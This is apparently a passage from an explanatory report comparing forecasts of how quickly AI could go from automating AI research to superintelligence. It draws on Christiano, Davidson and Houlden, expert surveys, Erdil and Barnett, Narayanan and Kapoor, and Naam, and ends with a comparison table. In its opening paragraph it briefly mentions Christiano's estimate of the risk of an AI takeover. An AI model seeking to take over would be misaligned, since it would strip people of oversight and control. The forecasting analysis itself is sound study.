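Christiano also thinks it "reasonably likely" that AI will make another ten years of progress before it slows down. If that progress came within a year, it would match the outcome that Davidson and Houlden consider about 20 per cent likely. In the lectures, published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said no quantitative model or comparable class of events can settle the risk of an AI takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion, and the same caution applies to his one-in-three estimate.

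His forecast is striking partly because his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* was the best-known argument for a slow takeoff. By "slow" he meant that world economic output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This definition concerns how much AI would change the world before the fastest growth began, so it allows for a short final step to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise suggests that gradual and rapid views may differ less than they seem, because in many model runs AI has already transformed the world by the time it fully reaches the human level.

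Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away, and outsiders dispute many of their premises. (Cotra and Christiano are married, so their agreement may not be fully independent.)

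### What surveys of researchers found

Much earlier surveys asked about the interval directly and got longer estimates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents to assume that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 per cent chance within 30.

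| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 5 per cent | 55 per cent |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |

People who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI expected the fastest transition. The mean probability of a transition within two years was 19 per cent, almost twice the median, so some respondents gave a fast transition much higher odds than the median.

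In a 2016 survey connected with the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers at two leading machine-learning conferences a similar question. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them was again 10 per cent. The median chance of explosive improvement in global technology within those two years was 20 per cent.

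These answers show that most researchers did not assume an intelligence explosion would happen. They are weak evidence today about how long the interval will be, because respondents could not know what modern language models would do and may have spent only minutes on the question. Neither survey specified how AI would reach human level, either. A respondent who imagined a system that was very expensive to run would reasonably expect a longer interval than one who imagined millions of fast copies.

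Most participants in Field and colleagues' interviews expected AI to move from assisting with AI development to doing it autonomously, but disagreed about what would come next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about the latest systems, though they may have joined because they already expected fast progress.

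### Why the interval could last years or decades

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubt that a software explosion would produce more than about a tenfold gain in algorithmic progress, mainly because software research needs computing power as well as labour. If they are right and superintelligence requires a millionfold gain in effective compute, a further 100,000-fold gain would be needed after the quick tenfold gain from software. That would take five years at the recent pace of tenfold a year, or about ten if software stopped improving and growth came only from chips.

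Davidson and Houlden reply that the explosion will likely last for at least several powers of ten. Neither side has data from a company with abundant AI labour and a fixed stock of chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, acknowledges this uncertainty in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, writing that self-improvement "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical."

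Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adapt slowly and that AI must learn much of what it needs from real-world use. They also doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which AI can rise far above people. In forecasting elections, for example, chance may prevent AI from doing much better than a well-trained person.

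Part of their argument concerns the use of AI, which can lag far behind its development. Alexander treats this lag as a separate "diffusion gap". He gives a 50 per cent chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. A company could build a superintelligence in its own laboratory during that gap. The argument about learning from real use applies more directly to the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, because slow feedback could hold back AI's abilities in fields outside AI research.

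Ramez Naam disputes the data that the forecasts start from. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares that data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The length of real research task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real work is messy.

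This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that convert benchmark scores into dates. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not released comparable figures, so his evidence does not contradict METR's finding there. It also covers only four months and is more relevant to when full automation will come than to how fast progress would be afterwards.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is sceptical of an intelligence explosion because nobody has observed one in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea, and because human teams designed all the recent advances. Both observations are accurate, but they are weak evidence about what happens next, since the theory predicts an explosion only after AI can do the research, which it could not do in those years.

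### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Most of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they can. Davidson and Houlden exclude pauses for safety or legal checks. The forecasts by Christiano and by Lifland and colleagues apply only if nobody slows down much, though all of these forecasters want companies to slow down.

That condition may not hold. Dario Amodei has called for all leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that by December Amodei had published a second essay on the subject and OpenAI had proposed tracking progress by how well its base models predict text.

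The effect on the interval would depend on when companies slowed down. Suppose a company trains four generations of AI between full research automation and superintelligence. If it tested each for three months before letting it do research, the interval would grow by a year, doubling the interval forecast in AI 2027. A year's pause before full automation would delay both full automation and superintelligence. It might even shorten the interval between them, because if the stock of chips kept growing 3.3x a year during the pause, companies could run about three times as many AI researchers when they resumed.

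### Where the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, median inputs | Full research automation | Three to six years of progress | 7 months to a little over 2 years |
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
| Aschenbrenner | Automated AI researchers | A decade of algorithmic progress | 1 year or less |
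| Kokotajlo and Lifland, AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's odds | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30 per cent under 1 year, 60 per cent under 3 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three within 1 year |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | AI as good as a typical person in most professions | AI far better than everyone in most professions | 10 per cent within 2 years, 75 per cent within 30 |
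| Example based on Erdil and Barnett's view | Full research automation | Millionfold gain in effective compute | 5 to 10 years |

The disputed value of *r* has the largest effect on the estimates. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if the stock of chips stays fixed, lowering *r* from 1.2 to 0.6 increases the time needed for three years' worth of progress from about seven months to twelve years. In practice, growth in chips alone would deliver that progress within about six years. A forecaster who thinks *r* is low should therefore expect the speed of chip production to determine how long the interval lasts.

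Much of the disagreement between AI 2027 and its critics is about how far limited computing power for experiments would hold back progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland think superhuman researchers could get hundreds of times more out of the same chips, while Erdil and Barnett expect progress to stall early for lack of chips. This overlaps with the dispute over *r*, since a shortage of experiments lowers the return to extra labour.

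Limits on software progress matter mostly to people who expect superintelligence to require a very large gain. Everyone in the table could agree that software might improve a thousandfold and still disagree about whether it could improve by another ten orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different limit, on how much better than people any system could be at some tasks.

Some estimates also differ because they define the period differently. Lifland's odds include the time AI would need to learn research taste, which Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves out. Christiano's forecast includes the wait for human-level AI. Someone who expected that wait to last five years would therefore have to reject his one-in-three estimate, even if they expected superintelligence to follow a month later.
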